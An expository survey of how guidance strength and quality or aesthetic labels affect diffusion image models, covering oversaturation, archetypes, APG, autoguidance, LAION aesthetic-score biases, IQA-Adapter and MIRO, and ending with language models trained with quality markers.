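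The unequal variances also shrink the overshoot. If the matching pictures follow N(1, 1) within N(0, 2), solving the same equation for the deterministic sampler puts the average sample at 2.4 when w = 7.5, and no scale raises it noticeably further. About 8% of real matching pictures lie beyond 2.4, so a single sample would be unremarkable. As a group, however, the samples are much more tightly clustered than real matching pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

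In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) considered an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1). They proved that when the guidance strength w is large, almost every sample guided towards the first group lies beyond about √w, so the samples drift without limit as w increases. They also analysed two classes that don't overlap. A picture from the requested class could not have come from the other, so the sharpened distribution is the same at every w. Guidance still moves the samples to the edge of their class furthest from the other class, because noise makes the classes overlap and a noisy picture from the middle of its class looks slightly ambiguous.

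Chidambaram and colleagues call these extreme samples "archetypes", and they are caricatures in the everyday sense. They count against a simple Goodhart account because every picture in the class scores equally on the measure, so it doesn't favour the extreme ones. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes the same push in guidance by a separate classifier, with larger scales bending the sampling paths away from the region where the classifier is uncertain.

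### Raising the scale in real models

Ho and Salimans tested guidance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into object classes. They generated 50,000 pictures of 128 × 128 pixels at each guidance strength and reported two standard metrics. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the overall distribution of generated pictures is from that of real ones, so lower is better. The Inception Score rises when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently, and guidance amplifies something close to that confidence.

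| Guidance scale w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The curves diverge in the way that suggests caricature under the two-curve test. But FID is an awkward held-out measure here because it gets worse when pictures lose variety, even if each one looks good. Ho and Salimans concluded that individual pictures became more faithful as variety fell. They also noted in a figure caption that strongly guided samples had saturated colours.

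In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that high guidance made pictures from Google's image generator Imagen highly saturated and unnatural. The training pictures had pixel values between −1 and 1, but high guidance pushed the model's predictions outside that range. The sampler then fed these predictions back into the network, which had never seen such inputs in training. This distorted the pictures and sometimes made the process diverge.

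Saharia and colleagues found that cutting every pixel value off at −1 and 1, which they call "static thresholding", prevented blank images but left the colours too strong. Their "dynamic thresholding" picks a limit s at each step from the largest pixel values in the prediction. If s exceeds 1, the sampler cuts values off at −s and s, then divides everything by s. If a prediction contains 0.5, 1.5 and 2, static thresholding turns them into 0.5, 1 and 1, so two different tones become the same. With s = 2, dynamic thresholding gives 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Dynamic thresholding made pictures more photorealistic and closer to their captions, especially at very large guidance scales.

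Later experiments measured colour directly and found that raising the guidance scale increased saturation but barely improved the match between picture and caption. In *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, Song and Lai (2025) ran Stable Diffusion XL, an open text-to-image model, at scales of 5, 10 and 15. Average saturation, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.34 and 0.39, and FID worsened from 91 to 96 and 113. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, barely moved, at 17.1, 17.1 and 17.4. In the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, saturation rose from 0.32 to 0.39, while the CLIP score again barely changed and FID worsened only slightly.

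Many automatic metrics would fail to detect this. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that most metrics for text-to-image models give higher ratings as the guidance scale rises from 5.5 to 20, except for the aesthetic score AES and the preference scorer PickScore. The paper attributes part of this bias toward high guidance to overlap between oversaturated pictures and the data used to train metrics on human preferences. A new sampling method can therefore appear to improve quality when it has only increased the effective guidance scale.

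The scale at which guidance starts to harm images varies. In *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026), which uses image models to produce a typical picture of a concept, scales from 1 to 5 gave malformed results, such as distorted monstera leaves, and a scale of 12 gave oversaturated ones. The best scale was higher for monstera than for zebras, which vary less. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) reports the same side effect in video models, where raising the scale everywhere also amplifies attributes nobody requested, visible as colour saturation.

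### Removing the colour

If oversaturation were simply the request taken too far, removing it should weaken the request's effect. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, found that it mostly doesn't. Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), starts from the update Δ = D_c − D_u. It splits Δ into a part parallel to the conditional prediction D_c and a part at right angles to it. When the parallel part points the same way as D_c, its only effect is to multiply the whole prediction by

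1 + (w − 1) · ‖Δ_parallel‖ / ‖D_c‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If the parallel part is 5% as long as the prediction, guidance at w = 15 multiplies every pixel value by 1.7 in that step. This is much like turning up the contrast in a photo editor. In sample pictures, guidance with only the parallel part increased saturation and hardly changed quality, while guidance with only the perpendicular part improved quality without the excess colour.

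APG drops the parallel part, limits the length of the update, and subtracts some of the previous updates, a step Sadat and colleagues call "reverse momentum". They compared APG with ordinary guidance on five models. The last column shows recall, the share of real variety that the generated pictures cover.

| Model and scale | Saturation, ordinary → APG | FID, ordinary → APG | Recall, ordinary → APG |
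|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, w = 4 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 10.4 → 6.5 | 0.48 → 0.62 |
| EDM2-XXL, w = 2 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 8.7 → 4.9 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| DiT-XL/2, w = 4 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 19.1 → 9.3 | 0.35 → 0.56 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, w = 10 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 27.5 → 22.2 | 0.41 → 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, w = 15 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 26.3 → 25.4 | 0.49 → 0.50 |

A classifier recognised the intended ImageNet class in 96% of APG's pictures and 97% of those made with ordinary guidance. With Stable Diffusion, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was the same for both methods to two decimal places. The extra colour from ordinary guidance therefore did little to make pictures match the request.

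The parallel part doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Sadat and colleagues restored it in EDM2-S but kept the other two changes, saturation rose only from 0.33 to 0.37, well below the 0.46 of ordinary guidance. One of those changes, limiting the length of the update, amounts to using less guidance wherever the update is large. Song and Lai found a smaller benefit than the original paper did. In their runs of Stable Diffusion XL at w = 15, APG lowered saturation from 0.39 to 0.36, compared with 0.28 to 0.18 in the original paper. The baselines differ so much that the two sets of runs must have used different settings.

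Song and Lai looked for the cause of oversaturation by separating each prediction into high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and low frequencies, which carry broad areas of colour and shade. When they removed the high frequencies, pictures lost detail but stayed oversaturated. They then set the low-frequency signal to zero in areas where it hardly changed from one step to the next, which reduced the oversaturation. Doing the same in fast-changing areas did not reduce it, and sometimes ruined the picture.

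Song and Lai explain this by accumulation. If a patch of sky receives a nudge of +0.1 at every step, the nudges add up, and a high w multiplies the total until the patch hits the limit of its range. Nudges that alternate, say between +0.3 and −0.2, largely cancel. Halving the low-frequency signal in the slowly changing areas lowered saturation at w = 15 from 0.39 to 0.32 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and from 0.39 to 0.37 in Stable Diffusion XL. Song and Lai call accumulation a "possible" root cause, which seems about right, since they judged the zeroing experiments from sample pictures. Their account is also compatible with APG's, because an update that keeps multiplying the same prediction will keep pushing a flat area of colour the same way.

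### Guidance for only some of the steps

Because the effects of guidance accumulate over steps, guiding fewer steps may be a simpler repair. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, searched for the best range of noise levels on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. With their largest model, guidance at every step did best at w = 1.2, with an FID of 1.81. Guiding only 6 of the 32 steps, at w = 2, lowered FID to 1.40. They concluded that guidance harms results at high noise levels, helps at middle ones, and makes little difference at low ones.

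Guidance at high noise does harm even without a trained network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues built a one-dimensional example with ideal denoisers, in which the data matching the condition formed two clusters. Guidance at w = 6 drove the sampling paths far outside the distribution early on, and one cluster almost vanished from the output. Both clusters appeared when guidance was turned off at high noise. They observed something similar in real models, where strong early guidance led to a few "template images" for each prompt.

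Limiting guidance to the middle steps reduced oversaturation in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and kept the crisp look. The measured effect on colour is modest, though. When Sadat and colleagues tried this in EDM2-S at w = 4, saturation fell from 0.46 to 0.39, compared with 0.33 for APG, so the middle steps evidently add much of the colour too. Researchers also disagree about which steps need less guidance. *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) recommends strong guidance early, to establish what the picture shows, and weak guidance late, to avoid "overly sharp, cartoonish details". That is nearly the opposite of switching guidance off in the early, high-noise steps. The two recommendations may reflect different aims, since early guidance reduces variety, which affects FID but doesn't matter to someone who wants one good picture.

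### Guidance without a stronger request

The most informative experiment for the Goodhart question keeps guidance but removes its push toward a stronger match with the condition. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) replaced the unconditional prediction D_u with one from a smaller, less-trained version of the same model. Both versions received the same condition, so the difference between their predictions couldn't include that push. This method, "autoguidance", set a record FID of 1.25 on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, without the usual loss of variety.

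Karras and colleagues explain the gain as error correction. Training heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to any real picture, so a model with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely and sometimes generates broken pictures. A weaker model makes similar but larger mistakes, so the difference between the two models' predictions points towards good pictures. To test this, they randomly disabled 5% of a good model's units, which worsened its FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Disabling 10% gave an FID of 15. Guiding the 5% version with the 10% version brought FID back to 2.55.

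Ordinary guidance probably benefits from the same effect by accident. Its unconditional prediction has to cover every class at once and is much worse than the conditional one. One of their models had an FID of 11.67 without class labels and 2.56 with them. Much of the quality that users gain by raising the guidance scale may therefore come from moving away from a bad model rather than from following the prompt more closely.

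*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that autoguidance also oversaturated samples once the guidance scale w passed about 2, even though the strong and weak models had the same condition. The part of the guidance update parallel to the prediction made up 50–60% of the update's length. With that part removed, w could reach 2.5 to 3 before oversaturation returned. Guidance can therefore oversaturate images without pushing them harder toward the prompt.

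A general property of prediction may explain why such different kinds of guidance have this side effect. A network with less information has to hedge, and a hedged prediction lies closer to the average picture. For ideal denoisers, averaging over real noisy pictures and their captions gives

E⟨D_c − D_u, D_c⟩ = E‖D_c − D_u‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The right-hand side can't be negative. On average, then, the guidance update lengthens the prediction, whatever the caption happens to be. If 0 stands for mid-grey, a longer prediction means pixel values further from grey. A weak model presumably hedges more than a strong one in much the same way.

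Raising guidance towards a drab subject, such as an elephant, would test what causes oversaturation. The pictures should become drabber if oversaturation is an exaggeration of the class, but gain saturation and contrast if it comes from lengthening the prediction. The saturation figures above can't distinguish between these explanations because they are averages over many subjects.

A defender of the Goodhart reading could still argue that the difference between a weak model and a strong one is a rough direction from worse pictures to better ones. Following it too far may exaggerate whatever separates the two models, including contrast, and so produce a caricature of quality without any quality label. I think this is a fair description of what happens, but it stretches Goodhart's law, because no scorer rates the pictures and no one selects them. The sampler only extends a difference beyond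 the range where it was informative.

### Errors in the network and in the steps

Two papers from 2026 attribute more of the problem to imperfect sampling. In *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, Luo, Yao and Li (2026) studied errors that are harmless without guidance. A network's errors may push noisy pictures around without changing the overall distribution, just as stirring an evenly mixed drink doesn't change the mixture. Guidance changes the distribution, so the same errors now move probability to the wrong places. For a class of Gaussian mixtures, they proved that these errors eventually account for most of the difference between guidance with a learned network and guidance with a perfect one.

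They also tried filtering the harmless-looking errors out of the predictions. In sample pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, this seemed to help objects keep their structure under strong guidance. Losing structure is more like breakdown than caricature. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that guidance shifts samples even when the scores are exact. Sadat and colleagues showed such a shift in a mixture of two 500-dimensional normal distributions, for which they could calculate the exact scores.

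Chidambaram and colleagues had already linked network error to breakdown. With two separate classes, the sampling path swings past the edge of the requested class and then returns, passing through regions where the network has had little training. They constructed cases in which even a tiny error in those regions prevents the path from returning, and suggested using the largest scale that avoids this. In a small ImageNet test with scales up to 25, they thought the pictures looked best at w = 5, the highest scale at which every pixel value stayed within the valid range.

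The size of the sampling steps also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, analysed a simplified model and traced the oversaturation of single-step generation to the numerical solver rather than the continuous process it approximates. Changing one coefficient in the update reduced saturation and gave a better FID than ordinary guidance in all nine settings tested on CIFAR-10. But coarse steps probably don't explain all of the oversaturation. Sadat and colleagues tried five common samplers on one model, and ordinary guidance gave a saturation of 0.42 or 0.43 with all five, while APG gave 0.30 to 0.32.

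"Too much guidance" thus describes at least three effects. The drift towards archetypes is closest to taking a request too far, because it exaggerates what distinguishes one class from the others and occurs even with a perfect network and exact sampling steps. The loss of structure at extreme scales probably comes largely from errors that guidance amplifies. Oversaturation is an intermediate case. It can occur without network errors or a stronger request, and samplers can remove much of it while the picture still matches the prompt.

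The formula works just as well with a high quality label in place of D_c and a low one in place of D_u, and developers have applied the same idea to language models. But guidance complicates any experiment on quality labels, because a picture generated with the label "best" at w = 7.5 may have garish colours even if the label itself has no effect on colour. To isolate the label's effect, researchers would have to generate images from the same prompts with a middling label at the same scale, or turn guidance off.

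## Image models given an explicit quality or aesthetic score

Abud and colleagues tested their quality-conditioned version of Stable Diffusion XL by changing only the quality label, keeping the prompts and guidance scale fixed. Their results therefore isolate the label's effect from the colour that guidance adds. The label's meaning depends on the scorer behind it. For aesthetics, this is usually the LAION predictor, which gives its highest scores to only a few kinds of picture.

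### What the LAION predictor rewards

The predictor's input is a CLIP embedding, the list of numbers in which the neural network CLIP summarises an image. CLIP puts pictures and texts with similar meanings close together, so an embedding records what a picture shows as well as how it looks. Schuhmann's team fitted their first version to 5,000 AI-generated pictures that people had rated from 1 to 10 for how much they liked them. For a picture with embedding e, the predicted rating is

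score = w · e + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The weights pick out one direction in the space of embeddings, and every step in that direction adds the same number of points. LAION, the non-profit that published the predictor, described a similar trick for image search in its project notes: adding an "aesthetic embedding" to the embedding of the search text brings up prettier results.

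In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used public documents to work out whose ratings trained the later, widely used version.

| Training images | Number | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an online competition, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography site |
| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
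| Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Fifty people supplied 87% of the ratings of AI-generated pictures, and most pictures in that set and in the logo set had only one rater. The ratings in the three sets also measure different things. Competition voters judged how good a photograph was for a theme, such as skyscapes, while the AI enthusiasts judged each picture on its own. Schuhmann gave the sets equal weight because the results suited his taste.

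Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement among voters. In the competition data, photographs that divided the voters tended to be unconventional. The predictor learned only the average rating, so a picture that half the voters loved and half disliked counts the same as one that everybody found passable. Asking for a very high score therefore means asking for a picture that almost nobody dislikes.

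Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The team also ran it on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. Of the 384 pictures by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted French city scenes, 376 passed 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 did, and none of Dalí's or Warhol's. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

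A high score reflects a picture's subject as well as the skill behind it. Taylor and colleagues drew a random sample of pictures from each score range. All 27 pictures scoring 6.5 or above showed landscapes or nature, cities, or people. Half of the 40 scoring below 5.5 showed inanimate objects. If a model learns from this predictor's labels, a prompt for four forks with a top aesthetic label combines two things that seldom occur together in the training data.

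The formula above is linear in the embedding, but the embedding responds to colour and brightness in complicated ways, so only experiments can show whether the score keeps rising with a marker such as strong colour or peaks at some level. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale. The LAION score was highest near the original and fell in both directions. Making the same change to everything except the skin lowered the score by a similar amount, so the effect had little to do with skin.

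In 54 faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL, by contrast, darkening the skin raised the LAION score and lightening it lowered the score, with no peak at the original. Xu takes this as a warning to people who audit scorers for bias using generated pictures. The result also matters for quality labels, because a scorer that penalises excess in real photographs may not penalise it in generated ones. The effects were only a fraction of a point, and Xu didn't test saturation.

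### The score input in Stable Diffusion XL

Stable Diffusion XL comes with an optional second model, the refiner, which improves detail in roughly the last fifth of the denoising steps and takes an aesthetic score as an input. The documentation of ComfyUI, a program for running image models, recommends a score of 7.5. An anonymous user guide, *SDXL Conditioning Settings* (2023), identifies the score as the LAION predictor's. Neither is a strong source, since a notice on the ComfyUI page says an AI wrote it, and the guide reports no tests.

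If they are right, the recommended value of 7.5 is already extreme. Only one in 3,800 of the web images that Schuhmann's team scored reached even 6.5. The refiner's training data may have been better than those web images, but people who leave the setting alone are probably still asking for something uncommon.

Neither source describes a test with a value above the training range. The guide does discuss whether setting the model's input for original image size to 4096 × 4096 pixels would give the best picture. It concludes "Not necessarily", because very high values affect the style and the training data at those sizes is probably sparse. An aesthetic score of 12 might similarly change the style, but only to a limited extent, because the refiner runs only after the layout is settled.

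### High, medium and low labels in IQA-Adapter

Abud and colleagues took Stable Diffusion XL, left its weights alone and trained a small add-on. The original model has attention layers, through which each part of the image draws on the words of the prompt. The add-on turns one or more quality scores into two extra "tokens", which play the same role as words, and gives them attention layers of their own:

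output = Attention(image, text) + λ · Attention(image, quality).

The multiplier λ is the adapter's strength. Training used about 3 million captioned images, followed by 170,000 with a LAION score above 6.5.

When Abud and colleagues mixed the quality tokens in with the text instead of keeping them separate, the correlation between requested and measured quality fell from 0.97 to 0.26. The mixed version still made somewhat better pictures than the original model, but the requested level had little effect on their quality. A plateau in such a model would therefore not be evidence about the limits of quality.

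For the main test they used an adapter trained on two scorers, LAION's and TOPIQ, which rates technical quality. They collected 300 prompts written by real users and made four pictures for each, using the same random seeds. One came from the original model and the others from the adapter with its labels at the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles of the training data. Then 1,017 people compared the pictures in pairs, giving more than 22,300 answers. The picture with the 99th-percentile label beat the original model's on 60% of prompts and lost on 32%. The high label also did better overall than the medium one, and the medium one better than the low one, so the label itself had an effect.

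The instructions make this result harder to interpret. Raters were told to judge visual quality by clarity, contrast, brightness and colour saturation, along with defects such as extra fingers, and they could not see the prompt. A picture could therefore win by having more of the features that serve as markers of quality, and it was not penalised for leaving out part of what the user had asked for. The study is good evidence that people like the look of pictures generated with a high label within the training range, but weaker evidence that those pictures are better in other ways.

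Automatic scores agreed with the human judgments. Adapters conditioned on a single scorer raised scores by 7–9% on average, and scores from the scorer that supplied the labels rose only slightly more than the others. Most of the adapters also raised scores more than rewriting the prompt or adding weighted quality tags did. In the two-curve test, this is the pattern expected from real improvement, at least up to the 99th percentile.

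The aesthetic label looks less effective when generated pictures are compared with real photographs. Abud and colleagues took the tenth of a large photo collection that their scorers rated highest and used FID to measure how closely generated pictures matched it (lower is closer). The original model scored 28.4. An adapter trained on one version of TOPIQ, for technical quality, improved this to 26.9. The combined adapter from the human study stayed at 28.4, and an adapter trained only on LAION aesthetic scores worsened it to 34.5. Lower variety could explain part of the difference.

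Changing the LAION-only adapter's label hardly changed the LAION score of its pictures. Abud and colleagues suspect the last stage of training, where every image scored above 6.5, so the labels barely varied and there was little to learn from them. The adapter also had the lowest overall result on GenEval, a test of prompt-following. Its prompts specify particular objects in particular numbers, colours and positions, and an object detector checks the pictures. The LAION-only adapter got 53.6% right, compared with 56.3% for the original model. Some other adapters lost points on counting because they added fine detail, a marker of quality, that sometimes included extra copies of the object.

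Raising the score label also seems to change pictures less near the top of the range found in the training data. With an adapter trained on a third scorer, pictures made at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles differed less from each other than pictures at other levels did. If scores are roughly normal, the step from the 90th to the 99th percentile is as large as the step from the 50th to the 85th, so it might be expected to change pictures by a similar amount. The differences could also be small because scores bunch together near the top of their scale.

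### How IQA-Adapter produced a caricature

Raising the strength λ alone stopped helping beyond about 0.75 and then made the images worse. The clearest exaggeration came from combining a strength of 1 with what Abud and colleagues call "negative guidance", which attaches a bad quality label to the prediction that guidance moves away from. The bad label is −δq, where q is the requested label, measured in standard deviations from the training average, and δ is a number the user chooses.

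A simplified calculation shows how strong this is. Suppose the network's prediction D changes in a straight line with the label, so that D(q) = D(0) + q · v for some fixed direction v. Leaving the text aside, guidance at scale g then gives

D(−δq) + g · [D(q) − D(−δq)] = D(0) + [g(1 + δ) − δ] · q · v.

The sampler acts as if the user had multiplied the label by the number in square brackets. At the study's guidance scale of 7.5, that number is 7.5 without negative guidance, 9.45 at the usual δ of 0.3, and 14 at a δ of 1. The 99th percentile of a normal distribution is 2.3 standard deviations above average, so at a δ of 1, a request for the 99th percentile becomes a request for about 33 standard deviations above average.

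A real network doesn't respond linearly, so the 33 is only illustrative. But the calculation explains how a model can overshoot the training range even when its labels stay within it. The adapter's normalisation step limits the effect of a very high input, but it doesn't prevent this overshoot, because guidance amplifies the difference between two predictions after the network has made them.

Moderate negative guidance raised the average gain across scorers from 9.0% to 10.9%. With both δ and λ at 1, the adapter sometimes produced images that Abud and colleagues call "over-stylized". Most scorers gave these images high scores, but the researchers thought the scores usually didn't reflect real improvement. They suggest that the adapter had learned preferences shared by scorers trained on different data.

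This is close to the definition of caricature, but the evidence is thin. It consists of sample pictures and the researchers' own opinion of them, because the human study tested only a strength of 0.5. If they are right, the two-curve test as people usually run it is less reliable, because a second scorer is a poor held-out measure when it has the same bias as the first. Adding more scorers doesn't help if they all give higher scores to the same style.

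### Seven scores at once in MIRO

In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) included quality scores from the start of a model's training. They gave each of 16 million captioned images seven scores, then trained a fairly small generator (0.36 billion parameters) on the images, captions and scores. One is LAION's aesthetic score. Three others, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, predict which picture people would prefer for a given prompt. Two measure how well the picture matches its caption, and one measures scientific accuracy.

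Dufour and colleagues sorted each score into bins holding equal numbers of images and gave the model the bin instead of the raw score. On their scale, 0 is the lowest bin and 1 the highest. By default, they request 1 on all seven scores and guide away from the prediction for 0 on all seven:

v = (1 + ω) · v(all 1) − ω · v(all 0).

Here v is the network's prediction of how to turn noise into a picture, and ω sets the strength. A high label in MIRO thus always comes with amplification. Dufour and colleagues describe the result as sampling from the pictures with top labels, reweighted by

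[p(top labels | picture) / p(bottom labels | picture)]^ω.

As with captions, guidance only approximates this reweighting.

They also trained versions with only one of the scores, with one left out, and with none. GenEval is out of 100.

| Labels used in training | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.18 | 0.52 | 52 |
| Aesthetic only | 6.65 | 0.00 | 33 |
| ImageReward only | 5.31 | 1.04 | 57 |
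| All seven | 6.28 | 1.06 | 57 |
| All except aesthetic | 5.05 | 1.03 | 63 |

The model with only an aesthetic label had by far the highest aesthetic score of these models but followed prompts much worse than the model with no labels. Its success rate fell even on simple requests, from 94% to 74% for producing a single object, from 68% to 42% for giving an object the right colour, and from 49% to 24% for counting. The other six single-score models all did at least as well on GenEval as the unlabelled one.

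One likely reason is that the LAION predictor scores images without their captions, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing can still score highly. The predictor's bias towards certain subjects probably makes this worse, because GenEval's prompts are about objects, while high LAION scores mostly go to landscapes, cities and people. Dufour and colleagues didn't examine what the failed pictures showed, but a drift towards high-scoring subjects would fit the numbers at least as well as exaggerated colour or sharpness would.

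Training on all seven scores removed most of the damage. The full model kept three quarters of the gain in aesthetic score and beat the unlabelled model on GenEval by five points. It also passed the unlabelled model's final aesthetic score in one nineteenth of the training time. Requesting high scores can therefore bring real improvement when some of the scores depend on the prompt.

### Turning one label down

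The most useful experiment in *MIRO* on over-asking raised the aesthetic label from 0 to 1 and held the other labels at their maximum. It used a stronger version of the model, trained with half of its captions written by an AI. The aesthetic score of the pictures rose throughout, from 3.7 to 6.3. GenEval peaked at 75 when the label was 0.625 and fell to 68 when it was 1. A CLIP-based measure of how well pictures matched their prompts, which Dufour and colleagues had kept out of the training labels, peaked earlier, when the aesthetic label was 0.375.

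In this two-curve test, the curves separate as they would if the model were caricaturing quality, even though the label stays within the training range. Both falling measures concern whether the picture shows what the user asked for. The paper doesn't measure colour, sharpness or any other marker of quality, so the rest of the evidence for caricature is missing. The lower setting, 0.625, also loses most of the visual appeal that the labels had added. Its aesthetic score was 5.24, not far above the 4.96 of an unlabelled model trained on the same captions.

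There are at least three possible causes. The first is the scorer, which may give higher ratings to less faithful pictures. Dufour and colleagues ran a relevant test for another purpose. They generated 128 pictures per prompt with the standard labels and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. The average aesthetic score rose from 6.28 to 6.81, and GenEval fell from 68 to 63. Choosing by ImageReward instead raised GenEval to 75. Best-of-n selection only chooses among finished pictures, so the scorer must be responsible for at least part of the loss.

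Another possible explanation is that few training images have top scores on all seven measures. If each top bin held a tenth of the images and the scores were independent, only one or two of the 16 million images would be in all seven top bins. Correlation between the scores raises that number, but there may still be few examples that match the default request. Lowering any of the labels would bring the request closer to the data. But if rarity were the main problem, leaving out any one of the scores should have helped. Leaving out the aesthetic score raised GenEval from 57 to 63, while leaving out each of the others lowered it or left it unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because leaving out a score also removes whatever the model could have learned from it.

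Guidance may also contribute. Lowering the label from 1 to 0.625 brings it closer to the 0 that the sampler moves away from, so guidance has a smaller difference to amplify. Separating this from the effect of the label itself would require repeating the sweep with guidance turned off.

Dufour and colleagues also tried making the top of each scale more selective. They divided each score into 64 bins and then divided the top eight again, so that the highest label covered fewer images. The aesthetic score rose from 6.28 to 6.40 and GenEval fell from 57 to 54. This looks like a small version of the same trade-off, but it may be noise. The paper gives the model's score for placing objects correctly as 19 in one place and 12 in another, a larger difference than the drop in GenEval. Using bins of equal width, which should also leave few images in the top bins, raised the aesthetic score to 6.32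 without lowering GenEval.

Neither *MIRO* nor the work on IQA-Adapter uses a label above the range seen in training. MIRO's labels are bins, and there is none above the top one. IQA-Adapter would accept a higher number, but Abud and colleagues didn't try one. In both studies, asking for more stopped helping at a point within the training range.

### Optimising the score directly

In all of these experiments, the scorer only labels the training images. Developers can instead use it to raise the score directly, either while the model generates a picture or by retraining the model. This is a much harsher test of the scorer, because it can lead to pictures unlike any that people have rated.

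When Abud and colleagues adjusted pictures to raise one scorer's rating, most other scores fell, but the LAION score tended to rise, even when the target was an unrelated scorer and the pictures acquired visible defects. A higher LAION score is therefore poor evidence of improvement, even in a study that never optimised for it. When TOPIQ was the target, new objects appeared in the pictures, and maps of the areas that influenced its score showed a shift from the subject to those objects.

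Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In DDPO, the best-known such method for diffusion models, the model generates pictures, a scorer rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Dufour and colleagues argue mathematically that this tends to collapse the output onto a narrow set of high-scoring pictures, whereas conditioning preserves the variety of the data. But their guarantee covers only the output averaged over all possible labels. A user who always requests the top label sees only the part of the output with that label, which may not be varied at all.

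Another method, which takes less compute, adjusts the random noise the model starts from instead of the model itself. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, did this with FLUX, an image generator that can produce a picture in a single step. They computed which small change to the noise would most raise the LAION score, made that change, and repeated this up to 500 times. The LAION score rose, but scores from HPSv2 and ImageReward, which they had not optimized for, steadily fell, and the pictures developed cartoon-like artifacts.

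Hwang and colleagues blamed the noise for the collapse in held-out scores. FLUX learned to start from pure random noise, and 500 adjustments leave a pattern in it that did not occur in training. They added a penalty for noise with the wrong average or spread, or with too much of its energy at particular frequencies. With the penalty, the LAION score rose faster and the held-out scores no longer collapsed. Both runs used the same scorer and generator, so much of the original collapse must have come from giving the generator noise unlike the noise it was trained on.

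Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, went further by reshaping every adjustment to have the same statistics as random noise. In 200 steps, the average LAION score rose from 5.99 to 8.91. PickScore, the held-out measure, went from 0.219 to 0.220, and the pictures were about as varied as before. Earlier methods had reached a LAION score of about 7.1 without lowering PickScore. Hwang and Sung call their pictures realistic, based on samples and automatic scores.

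A score of 8.9 is extraordinary, given that the median for Cortès, whose street scenes did so well in the audit by Taylor and colleagues, is 7.1. Of all the results here, this comes closest to asking for a 12 and getting it, and the output didn't break down. But the aesthetic score rose by nearly three points with almost no gain in predicted human preference. In *MIRO*, on different prompts, a gain of 1.1 points came with a rise in PickScore from 0.212 to 0.220. The two-curve test would show a steep curve beside a flat held-out one for a caricature, but also for a harmless change that affects only the LAION score. Measuring the saturation and sharpness of the optimised pictures, and asking people to compare them with the originals, would distinguish the two.

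## Language models trained on quality labels or steered by strength

Developers can give a language model quality labels without adding layers to it, by putting a special word or number at the start of each training example.

### From a single marker to a row of numbers

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used just two labels. A scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training text, and the researchers put a "good" marker before those above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. In three separate experiments, "good" meant text without insults, text without personal data, and Python code without style violations. Text generated after the "good" marker had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained without markers. Toxicity was still falling when training ended.

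Such labels give a model little opportunity to exaggerate signs of quality, because a text can't contain fewer than zero insults and a user with only two markers to choose from can't request anything better than "good".

In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 complete a large set of prompts, sorted the completions into five equal groups by score, and trained the model to associate a label with each group. They then requested completions with the top label, added these to the pool, sorted everything again and repeated the process. As better completions entered the pool, the score needed for the top label rose, so the model could end up well above the top fifth of its original output without ever receiving an unfamiliar label.

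When the goal was low toxicity, the chance that at least one of 25 completions was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. Human judges found Quark's completions more fluent than GPT-2's in 26% of comparisons and less fluent in 19%. When the goal was positive sentiment, the share of positive completions to neutral prompts rose from 50% to 95%, and judges found Quark's completions more fluent in 36% of comparisons and less fluent in 10%.

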